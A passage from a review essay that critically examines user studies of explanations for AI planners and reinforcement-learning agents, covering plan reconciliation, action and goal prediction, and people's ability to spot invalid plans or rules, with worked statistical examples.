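The two measures agreed more often than the eleven cases suggest. By the paper's percentages, 57 people failed to repair their plans, and 46 of them had also missed at least two questions. The other eleven are too few to be a good reason to prefer one measure to the other. The preferred measure is also the only one on which VizXP did significantly better. The repaired plan is the more relevant outcome for a person who has to work with the planner afterwards.

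Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar result when they changed how they presented goal conflicts without changing the computed content. People rated the conversational version higher but didn't make significantly better plans with it.

Every participant in the VizXP study received an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations taught. They must have had some effect, because participants built their first plans from a false description and most ended up with plans that worked under the true one. But a few may have planned hub-to-hub flights from the start because that seemed sensible, and would have needed no correction.

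### An experiment with a comparison group

Olz, Wierzba and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, studied hierarchical planning, in which the planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. A holiday, for instance, breaks down into travel and sightseeing, and travel into driving or flying. Engineers usually write down what the single actions require and change, but not what the large tasks do, so a reader has to work that out. A program can infer it, and the researchers tested whether showing people the result helps, using a comparison group that received no additional information.

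In one study, 200 people with programming skills saw a robot arm that draws letters on a grid of nine positions. Large tasks, such as "Draw an L", were made up of smaller strokes. For 100 participants, the display also listed what each large task requires and changes. In three exercises, everyone then ticked the positions the arm would have visited by the end.

The group with the additional information made a median of 6 mistakes, compared with 8 in the group without it (p = 0.03). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which could also detect harm, would have roughly doubled the p-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the three exercises showed a significant difference on its own. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person without the information would have made more mistakes than a randomly chosen person with it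 about 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

The group with the information had the answers to at least the first two exercises on screen. They could copy them without understanding how the strokes combine, so their fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean they understood the task better. They still made surprisingly many mistakes: half of them got at least 6 of 27 boxes wrong, assuming every exercise listed all nine positions as the first one did. About two thirds of all participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task, and any who couldn't yet read the planner's notation would have gained little from correct statements written in it. Olz and colleagues think their tutorial may have been too short.

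### Saying less, or saying it later

A program can leave out some information if people struggle with the amount. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) describes a method that estimates how detailed a person's picture of the task is and looks for an explanation at that level. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) reports better task performance and lower mental load in tests of explanations that hide detail.

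A program can also spread the corrections out, giving each one when it becomes relevant. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) give the example of a voice assistant on a morning when there are no coffee beans, an early meeting has appeared in the calendar and the car has broken down. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee and the car when it's time to call a taxi. In their experiment with a simulated rover, people rated these explanations less demanding on a standard workload questionnaire and preferred them to the alternatives.

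Explanations that reduce effort are useful, but they don't necessarily give people a more accurate picture of the planner's rules. One version of the method requires only the next action to make sense, on the assumption that busy people don't look back. A person could find every step reasonable when it happens but finish with beliefs under which the earlier steps make no sense, and a workload questionnaire wouldn't reveal this.

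*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) measured workload separately from understanding in experiments on explanations of what an agent receives rewards for. The explanations varied in complexity and in how far they departed from the truth. Understanding was tested by having participants rank what mattered to the agent and pick out its best behaviour. Studies of when and how much to explain a plan could also measure the two separately.

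Finding out what a particular person believes is also a problem. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a docking station, where it recharges and has fragile boxes checked. A new employee finds this odd. Telling him that the station recharges the robot won't help if he thinks its battery is full. The paper proposes asking similar people which steps look odd after which messages, and training a program to predict their answers, instead of writing down a full model of the employee's beliefs. The program can then choose the messages that take the least effort to communicate and still make the behaviour look normal.

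This makes the method practical, but its aim becomes making the plan seem less odd rather than correcting the person's picture of the rules. An employee who assumes that every detour is for charging won't find a visit with a fragile box odd, so the program would have nothing left to explain to him, even though he has misunderstood why the robot went there.

### When the planner is the one who is wrong

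The explanations discussed so far bring a person's picture of the rules closer to the planner's. This helps only if the planner's model is correct, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that it may be wrong.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the robot and its user correct each other. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the robot can't open a drawer. A language model compares the question with the robot's records of known objects, visible objects and possible actions, and reports the first mismatch it finds, such as a record that the drawer is already open. The user can reply that it's closed, and the program changes the record.

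The researchers tested the system's answers in 40 prepared situations, running each three times. When an object was missing from the robot's records, the system explained this correctly every time. It explained unmet requirements correctly 79 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent once it had a small dictionary. The language model had sometimes mistaken a kitchen cabinet, which the robot had stored under its IKEA product name, for an IKEA bag. One of the researchers marked the answers, as did a language model of the same type as the one that wrote them, and their marks agreed closely.

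These figures describe the explanations but don't measure what users learn from them. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) doesn't measure this either. It evaluates a program's estimate of the current situation when a person and an AI system hand over a task. The paper deliberately limits reconciliation to facts about the situation and excludes the wider model. It supports this choice by citing hospital handovers, where staff report a patient's condition separately from their recommendations.

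Besch and colleagues suggest a user study to test whether people find the method helpful and whether it increases trust and improves teamwork. The study would benefit from including some users who are mistaken. If a user insists that a closed microwave is open, the program accepts the claim without checking it, so its information becomes wrong too.

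## Whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do

Someone who correctly understands an agent's rules and goals should be able to predict its next action, so many researchers test understanding by asking participants to make such predictions. In some studies, participants also write down the reasons for their predictions.

In the main experiments of this kind, the agents play video games. They learned their policies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The explanations come from the agent's estimates of future reward, a separate model of what its actions lead to, or recordings of its behaviour. There is no list of preconditions to show people, because nobody wrote a planning model for these agents.

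### What a correct prediction is worth

Suppose the delivery robot is at the depot with no parcels, 5 units of charge and a charger next to it. It can recharge, drive to the clinic, drive to the school, or wait. Someone who picks at random has a 25 per cent chance of being right, but anybody who assumes that the robot acts sensibly will choose recharging. If 90 per cent of people get it right without an explanation and 92 per cent with one, the explanation added only 2 points, which could easily be luck, even though 92 per cent is far better than guessing.

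Now suppose the designers accidentally rewarded the robot for using up charge, so it sets off for the school and strands itself there. Almost everyone who assumes the robot will act sensibly will predict wrongly, and perhaps 4 per cent of the no-explanation group will be right. If 25 per cent of the explanation group are right, their score looks like guesswork even though it is about six times the other group's.

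To measure how much an explanation helps people predict an agent's actions, a study needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without an explanation. Comparing accuracy with chance isn't enough, because the chance of guessing right is the same with or without an explanation. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend including a no-explanation group and warn that an agent's next action can be easy to guess. They add that the explanations in such a test can't name the next action, since that would give away the answer. Their paper proposes measures but doesn't test them on people.

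### A tank with four targets

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects on a map. The agent gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to friends or the tank itself. The researchers tested two kinds of explanation.

Reward bars split the agent's estimate of future reward into types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. For each action:

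value of the action = sum of its reward bars

In an invented example, attacking a big fort is worth 120 points for damage to the enemy and −40 for damage to friends, for a total of 80. Attacking a small fort is worth 90 and −5, for a total of 85, so the agent attacks the small fort. The bars let a person see that trade-off.

Saliency maps use bright colours to highlight the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's estimates. A program makes them by changing one object at a time, for instance altering its health by 30 per cent or turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimates shift.

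The 124 participants had not studied computer science or taken a course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned lab sessions of one to six people to see saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants first clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. An explanation could help only with later decisions, so better predictions would mean people had learned something about the policy.

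At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions against four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People with both explanations scored significantly higher than people with neither (p = 0.005). A strict correction for the six possible pairs of groups would raise that p-value only to about 0.03. People with just one of the explanations did not score significantly higher than people with neither.

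Some of the gain may have come from people reading the answer off the display. The reward bars show that the agent picks the action with the highest total, and "maximizes its score" is one of the four ideas. Of the 46 people who mentioned it, 36 had seen the bars. There is also evidence that the bars gave people a deeper understanding. All eight people who noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking enemies, had seen the bars. The evidence for the saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to dying had seen the maps, but about half of all participants had seen them, so chance could easily produce that split.

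The 2019 paper reports no overall advantage for any group in predicting the agent's decisions, and no improvement over the session. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, shows that the results varied widely from one decision to the next.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the no-explanation group predicted correctly |
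| 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The no-explanation group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations the least |
| 3, 4 and 7 | People who had seen reward bars were more accurate than people who had not |

Only decisions 3, 4 and 7 had an enemy tank on the map. Most people expected the agent to deal with a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy. The reward bars help because they show that destroying a fort brings more points.

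Anderson and colleagues think that the group with both explanations did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because it had too much information to process. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for this. If the order of the four groups were random at every decision, the same pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten. But other results support the idea. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw reward bars also rated their mental effort higher than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

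The researchers argue that adding up the decisions would make opposite effects cancel out. That is a good reason to look at the decisions separately as well. But the total matters to a person who works with an agent, because she meets easy and hard situations in the same afternoon.

An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), had people predict the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Saliency maps that highlighted important objects helped them no more than plain screenshots did. One possible reason comes from outside user research. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue that the stories people read into saliency maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. For example, a highlighted ghost shows that the ghost affects the agent's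 choice, but not whether the agent is fleeing it or hunting it.

### Asking why in StarCraft II

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, found a clearer benefit for prediction. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and attack each other. Their explanations describe what an action changes and how those changes affect the reward. For example, if a person asks why the agent isn't building barracks, the answer is that it prefers to have more supply depots because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. A person must specify which things affect which, and a program learns the strength of each effect while the agent trains.

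The researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. One group received short causal explanations and another received more detailed ones. A third received explanations from an older method, so they were told only that an action was likely to increase some relevant quantity. The last group watched the game without explanations.

Everyone watched five clips and, in the explanation groups, could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing. This means that:

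score = 8 + correct predictions − wrong predictions

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would therefore score 8 out of 16. The averages fell by no more than 0.1 when the researchers gave that answer no points, so hardly anybody used it. Halving the recalculated averages gives the average number of correct predictions.

| Group | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
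|---|---|---|
| Short causal explanations | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant quantities | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.24 |

The short causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the older method (p = 0.034). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain over no explanation is about 0.5 to 4.3 points, equivalent to between a quarter of a prediction and just over two predictions out of eight. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097), but it didn't differ significantly from the short one either. The older method barely improved on no explanation (p = 0.93), so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from having something to read.

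How much people learned from the clips alone is harder to determine, because the paper doesn't make clear whether each question had two or three possible actions besides "I don't know". If there were two, guessing would give 4 correct predictions on average, and the no-explanation group had learned almost nothing. If there were three, guessing would give about 2.7, and that group had learned a fair amount. The comparison between groups holds in both cases.

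People rated the short causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's, but not significantly better at helping them understand, even though the prediction scores were supposed to measure understanding. Madumal and colleagues had also expected better understanding to increase trust, but they found no significant difference in how confident people were in the agent or how predictable, reliable or safe they considered it. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent isn't a trustworthy player, in which case unchanged trust would be a good result.

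Several differences could explain why this study found an overall benefit and the tank study didn't. The StarCraft participants finished learning before the test began and could choose what to ask about, while the tank participants had to predict, read and revise their ideas at the same time. The StarCraft participants also chose their predictions from only some of the agent's possible actions, whereas the tank participants could click on any target.

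### Showing people the moments that matter

Explanations of single decisions leave people to piece the whole policy together. A behaviour summary shows them a selection of the agent's play instead. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the selection with a simple measure:

importance of a situation = expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the worst action

In an empty corridor, it matters little which way Pac-Man goes. When a ghost is one step away, a wrong turn can end the game, so the difference between moves is large and the program saves that moment with the play around it. A summary contains five such clips.

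The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better player. Each participant saw every kind of summary.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, clips of the important moments led to more correct choices than clips of random moments or of the start of the game. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high as with random clips, so if half of the choices were right with random clips, about 70 per cent would be right with the important ones. The opening clips could mislead people, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high as with random clips.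 A version that avoided showing similar moments twice did better still when the two agents were close in ability.

These are solid results about judging which agent is better, where a guess is right half the time, but they don't show that people could predict the agents' moves. A spectator can see that one chess player is stronger than another without being able to predict either player's next move. Amir and Amir suggest that future studies measure prediction.

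Even comparing agents can be difficult with such summaries. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may regard the same situations as important and act alike in them, yet differ widely in ability elsewhere. Its method therefore focuses on situations where the agents disagree.

Huber and colleagues combined behaviour summaries with saliency maps in 2021. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that their study found the maps did not explain single decisions well, and replaces them with bar charts of the agent's decomposed rewards.

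### Naming the goal instead of the next move

More recently, researchers have questioned whether studies should ask people to predict an agent's next move. An agent may take thousands of actions in a game, and most of them reveal little about its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the agent's goal instead. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One aimed to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, another to survive, and the last to lose a life as fast as possible.

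The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person used four kinds of explanation, in random order, and answered four questions with each. There were four possible goals, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| What people received | Goals named correctly |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing on from a similar situation | 53.0% |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
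| A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

The result for the chart comes mostly from one goal. People recognized the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

People who read the next action did best with the agent that wanted to survive, identifying its goal correctly 46.5 per cent of the time, but they also chose "survive" more often than any other answer, whichever agent they saw. Someone who always answered "survive" would be right only about that agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agents were behaving rationally, an assumption that also makes the charger question easy.

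With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have read a consistent but mistaken meaning into the maps, which is worse than if the maps had been uninformative.

The study had no group that received no explanation, although Towers and Gyevnar had recommended one earlier the same year. A still picture of the maze might already give some clues, so the 53 per cent for the video can't all count as a benefit of the explanation. The video was still clearly more useful than the other three explanations, but people didn't seem to notice how much more. They rated their understanding of the explanation at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the next action, even though the video led to almost twice as many correct answers.

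Some newer studies still rely on participants' opinions. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) rated causal explanations highly for predictability and for helping them understand the agents.

### Habit, reasons and noise

The sentence naming the next action gives people the answer to an ordinary prediction question, but they still named the goal only slightly more often than chance. A person can therefore know what an agent will do without knowing why, and vice versa.

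A person can predict an agent's actions well from its past behavior alone. If the delivery robot has taken the river road with every box of medicine, Ines can predict that it will do so again without knowing that the road uses less charge. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* describes two ways people might predict what an agent will do in new situations. They might assume it will act as it did in similar cases, or they might work out what it gets rewards for and reason from there. In the paper's computer simulations, a summary worked best when the simulated viewer used the method the summary was designed for. A collection of typical moments may therefore be more useful to people who predict from similar cases than to people who reason from rewards.

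To tell whether someone predicts from habit or from knowing the agent's reasons, a researcher needs a situation in which the two lead to different predictions. Suppose that because of roadworks the river road uses 7 units instead of 4, and the robot's policy takes this into account. The market road still uses 6. Ines will expect the river road out of habit, while someone who knows the reason for the robot's usual choice will expect the market road. Four of the eight StarCraft clips partly tested this, because people had to combine pieces of explanations they had seen separately, and participants did slightly worse on those clips. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently, which is difficult to answer from habit alone.

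The opposite case is a person who knows the reasons but predicts badly because the agent is noisy. Suppose the robot follows its policy 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of four actions at random. One time in four, the random pick will happen to be the action the policy recommends, so that action occurs 85 per cent of the time. Nobody can expect to score higher than that, however well they understand the robot. If people score 60 per cent without an explanation and 70 per cent with one, a fair measure of the benefit is:

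share of the possible gain = (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 40 per cent

Researchers can find the highest prediction accuracy possible by restarting the agent many times from the same situation and counting how often it takes its most common action. Participants could also divide 100 points among the four actions by how likely they think each is. A person who understands the noisy robot would give 85 points to the recommended action and 5 to each of the others, and would deserve full marks even when the robot takes one of the other actions.

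The agent in the tank game always chose the action with the highest estimated reward after training, so noise in its choices can't explain the results. Participants given both explanations described the agent best but were the least accurate at predicting three of its decisions. They may have known which factors affected the agent's choices but not had enough time to weigh them all. Giving some of them unlimited time would help test this, since their predictions should improve if time was the problem.

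Asking for a reason with each prediction also helps, if researchers score the reasons separately. Someone who predicts correctly but gives a wrong reason may have relied on habit or luck. A wrong prediction with a right reason may reflect noise or a slip in the reasoning. People can make up a plausible reason after choosing, so this works best when combined with changed situations like the roadworks. Madumal and colleagues asked participants to explain their predictions, but they report using the answers only to exclude people who wrote gibberish or just a word or two.

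## Whether explanations help people spot invalid or poor plans

Someone may correctly predict that a delivery robot will take the river road without noticing that it is a bad choice today. This matters most when a person has to approve a plan before the robot acts on it. Several studies have therefore asked people to judge plans, rules or single decisions, and checked whether their judgments were correct.

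### Three ways for a plan to be bad

| Fault | Example | What a person must know to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is invalid | The robot loads the medicine and drives off with its lid open | What each action requires and changes |
| The plan is valid but costly | The robot takes the market road for 6 units when the river road uses 4 | What the alternatives cost |
| The plan serves the wrong goal | The robot takes the medicine to the school because a dispatcher entered the wrong destination | What people actually want |

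A program can check a plan against the planning model and report any action whose requirements aren't met. An optimal planner also rules out poor plans, to the extent that its model is correct. Neither can detect a mistake in the model itself, such as a wrong destination or a flood that nobody has added to it.

Human checkers are therefore most useful for faults that the planner can't detect, and an explanation may still help them find these. If the dispatcher reads that the robot is driving to the school to unload the medicine there, she has a good chance of noticing the wrong destination, even though the program that wrote the sentence didn't detect the error.

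### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A person's hit rate is the share of the bad plans that she flags as bad, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the good plans that she flags as bad.

Suppose Ines and Tom each check 20 plans, of which 10 are bad.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans flagged (hits) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Good plans flagged (false alarms) | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct judgments | 80% | 75% |
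| Sensitivity (d') | 1.68 | 1.53 |

Tom catches more bad plans, but partly because he flags more plans of every kind. Sensitivity, written d', separates the ability to tell good plans from bad ones from the general habit of flagging:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

On a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. For Ines, d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. For Tom, it is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53.

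The formula assumes that the checker finds each plan suspicious to some degree, finds bad plans more suspicious on average, and flags every plan above some threshold of suspicion. The value of d' is the difference in average suspicion between good and bad plans, in standard deviations. If Tom lowers his threshold, his hits and false alarms both go up, but his d' stays the same. Someone who flags 70 per cent of the bad plans and 70 per cent of the good ones has a d' of zero.

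An explanation can change how readily people flag plans as bad without helping them distinguish bad plans from good ones. A reassuring explanation may lead people to flag fewer plans of both kinds, while a list of warnings may lead them to flag more. A study that counted only the bad plans people found would overstate the benefit of warnings, because it would miss the good plans they wrongly flagged.

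The checker with the higher d' isn't always the more useful one. If a missed bad plan counts as 10 points of harm and a needless check counts as 1, Ines's mistakes total 22 points and Tom's total 14. With so few plans, a single answer can also change the ranking. If Tom had flagged three good plans instead of four, his d' would be 1.81, higher than Ines's.

Some studies report precision, the share of a person's flags that are right. For example, *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), a study of explanations for learned policies, reports the percentage of abnormal decisions that participants found and the percentage of their reports that were mistaken. The study also measured whether the agent performed better after the reported decisions were changed, which is a good test of whether the reports were useful.

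Precision depends heavily on how common bad plans are. If Ines kept the same two rates but only 5 of 100 plans were bad, she would catch 4 of them and flag 19 good ones. Only 17 per cent of her flags would be right, compared with 80 per cent before, although her ability had not changed.

### Judging whether a plan is the best one

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* describes two 2019 studies. In the first, participants wrote corrections for a commander with an outdated map. In the second, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they asked for the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. Before judging, they could request an explanation, which corrected their map, and they could pass if they were still unsure.

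When the robot gave its own optimal plan, the program randomly chose the explanation from the three lists in the example of Dina at the depot: the full list, the list restricted to the plan, or the smallest sufficient list. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the list restricted to the plan could show that the plan would work but not that it was optimal.

| What the participant did | Points |
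|---|---|
| Judged the plan correctly | +50 |
| Called an optimal plan suboptimal, or the reverse | −20 |
| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Passed | 0 |
| Approved a plan that the robot could not execute | −400 |

These points affect how to read the answers. If a participant thinks her answer has a probability p of being right, and she is sure that the plan can at least be executed, then:

expected points = 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

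Answering scores more on average than passing, which scores zero, whenever the chance p of being right is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so guessing at random would be right half the time and earn 15 points on average. Many of the correct answers may therefore have been guesses.

Only the 400-point penalty gave people a reason to pass. Someone choosing an answer by coin toss does better to pass if she thinks there is more than about a 1 in 28 chance that the plan can't be executed. The researchers mentioned the penalty to discourage careless answers, but the study contained no such plans. Participants were looking for a fault that wasn't there, so the study can't show whether explanations help people find invalid plans.

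Asking for an explanation deducted 5 points, so it improved a participant's expected score only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 7 percentage points. Someone who asked every time and was always right would score 540, the minimum score for the highest bonus, $10.

People who asked for explanations usually gave the answer that the explanation supported. After a complete explanation, they mostly recognized that the plan was optimal. When the explanation proved only that the plan would work, they mostly said that it would work but not that it was optimal. The second result is more informative because it suggests that people examined the corrections in the explanations rather than calling every explained plan optimal.

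However, neither result shows that people can detect a suboptimal plan, because the robot's plan was optimal in both cases. Participants who doubted it after an incomplete explanation were still reasoning well from what they had seen.

The study did include suboptimal plans. On some maps, the robot could choose a plan because it looked optimal on the commander's outdated map, even if the robot knew of a better one. These plans came with an empty explanation, because in theory the commander would have nothing to ask about. Participants still asked about them roughly a third of the time. Their suspicion was reasonable, but when they asked, the robot gave them no corrections that could have shown the plan was suboptimal.

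It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed to the correct answers. The researchers scored the judgments of people who had chosen to ask for an explanation, and those people may have been more careful than the rest. About 40 per cent of the time, participants didn't ask even though the plan looked suboptimal on their map. The researchers attribute this mainly to the limits of human reasoning, but some people may have felt sure enough to save the 5 points. A no-explanation group would have shown how many plans people could judge correctly from the map alone.

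The preprint of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* adds that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily than the other. Its counts are unreliable because they total 447 cases (382 that required explanations, plus 25 and 40 with other kinds of plan), while 27 people with 12 maps each could produce at most 324. The published version still reports 27 participants but omits the counts.

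Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. The robot never gave them a plan that failed, so more trust was a sensible response. But the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether trust grew because of the explanations or because participants saw a dozen maps without a failed plan.

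### Explanations that give away the answer

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues asked 30 people recruited through Prolific to judge plans, some of them incorrect, for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each participant saw two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. One planner was a classical search program. The other three used GPT-4o, a large language model. One of these gave only the plan, one added explanations, and one let participants have part of the plan rewritten.

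| Planner | Correct plans | What people saw before they accepted or rejected | Correct judgments out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 100% | The plan | 1.76 |
| Language model | 50% | The plan | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | 50% | The plan, whether it was correct, and why | 1.76 |
| Language model with rewriting | 50% | The plan and a rewritten version | 1.38 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people evaluate plans, since the average rose from 1.52 to 1.76 (p = 0.020). But the explanations began with the verdict. A participant might read that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to its room, and only then decide whether to accept it. With the plain language model, people had to decide before learning the verdict. Since people knew the verdict in only one condition when they decided, the comparison can't show that explanations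 make anyone better at finding faults.

Surprisingly, the participants who saw explanations did not all score 2 out of 2. About 12 per cent of their judgments were still wrong, so some of them must have overlooked the verdict or disbelieved it. Perhaps they saw no reason to believe a planner's assessment of its own plans when half of them were wrong, although the researchers had in fact written the explanations by hand.

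If a program can tell that a plan is invalid and name the faulty step, it can reject the plan without human help. A more useful test would give people an explanation without a verdict, such as the purpose of each step, and see whether they notice when a step can't happen. Half the plans should be sound, so that researchers can compare d' with and without the explanation.

The printed statistics also contradict each other. The paper gives a Z of −4.59 with the p-value of 0.020, but that Z would correspond to a p-value of about 0.000004. For the rewriting condition, it gives a Z of −4.23 with a p-value of 0.285. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which normally leaves out people who scored the same under both conditions. Putting 29 people into the formula without leaving out anyone for this reason gives both Z values exactly as printed. (The averages also fit 29 participants,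 but not 30.) The very large effect sizes in the paper are based on the same Z values, so they are wrong too.

The p-values are more believable. The p-value for explanations is consistent with eight people judging one more plan correctly with the explanation, one person judging one fewer, and the other twenty doing equally well in both conditions. This difference is small, given that the explanation contained the answer.

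Chen and colleagues also suggest that people judge plans more accurately when the planner is more often correct, although the difference between the classical planner and the plain language model was not significant (p = 0.071). A tendency to accept plans could produce the same pattern even if participants were equally good at judging plans in both conditions. Someone who accepts every plan scores 2 out of 2 with a planner that is always right and 1 out of 2 with a planner that is right half the time. Participants accepted 88 per cent of the classical planner's plans. If they accepted the language model's good plans equally often, their average score of 1.52 with that model means that they rejected 64 per cent of its bad plans.

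Explanations did not significantly change trust, which participants rated from 1 to 7. Whether the plans were correct mattered much more. Trust in the classical planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after participants learned that its plans were correct, while trust in the plain language model barely changed, going from 3.97 to 3.85 after they learned whether its plans were correct. Compared with the plain language model, the option to rewrite part of a plan came with slightly higher trust (4.45 at the end) and slightly less accurate judgments, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues think participants may have assumed the rewritten plan was correct and checked it less carefully.

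An explanation could make people trust the planner more after a good plan and less after a bad one, leaving their average trust across the two plans unchanged. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of adjustment as one possible interpretation of their result.

The researchers chose the 50 per cent accuracy to approximate what two papers from 2024 had observed. The figure doesn't apply to GPT-4o on every planning task, or to the considerably stronger models released since. If the planner failed less often, people would have fewer failures to find and less reason to keep looking for them.

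### Rules that permit the wrong result

Sometimes a person has to approve a rule that many plans could satisfy, rather than a single plan. For example, a dispatcher might have to approve the rule that the delivery robot must get the medicine to the clinic by noon and never drive with its lid open. A plan that leaves the robot at the clinic all night satisfies this rule. If the dispatcher imagines the usual trip, in which the robot comes back, she will approve a rule that doesn't guarantee what she wants.

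*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can find such gaps. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as "the robot must always stay out of this area" or "it must reach the flag within 20 seconds". Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than their authors.

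In their own experiment, 62 participants saw the starting position for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule for the blue team. They had to say whether the rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), whether no plan could obey it, or whether it allowed plans that lose. Each person judged 30 rules, drawn at random from 60, and earned more for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right. That is better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three answers, which suggests some understanding, but worse than the roughly 50 per cent they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the rules were valid.

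More often than not, participants judged a rule valid, even when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That confirms that a rule can lead to a win, but it misses the possible losses that a safety check is supposed to catch.

The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The hard part seems to be thinking through all the plans that a rule allows, which readers still have to do when the rule is in English.

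People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored higher, although the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 most experienced participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An expert's confidence would therefore be of little help in deciding which approved rules to recheck.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, which prevents participants from simply accepting every rule. The same method would suit plans, since it measures how well people tell valid plans from invalid ones, regardless of how readily they report a problem. The researchers also suggest pairing each rule with examples of the behaviour it allows. A picture of the robot spending the night at the clinic would probably help the dispatcher more than a clearer version of the rule.

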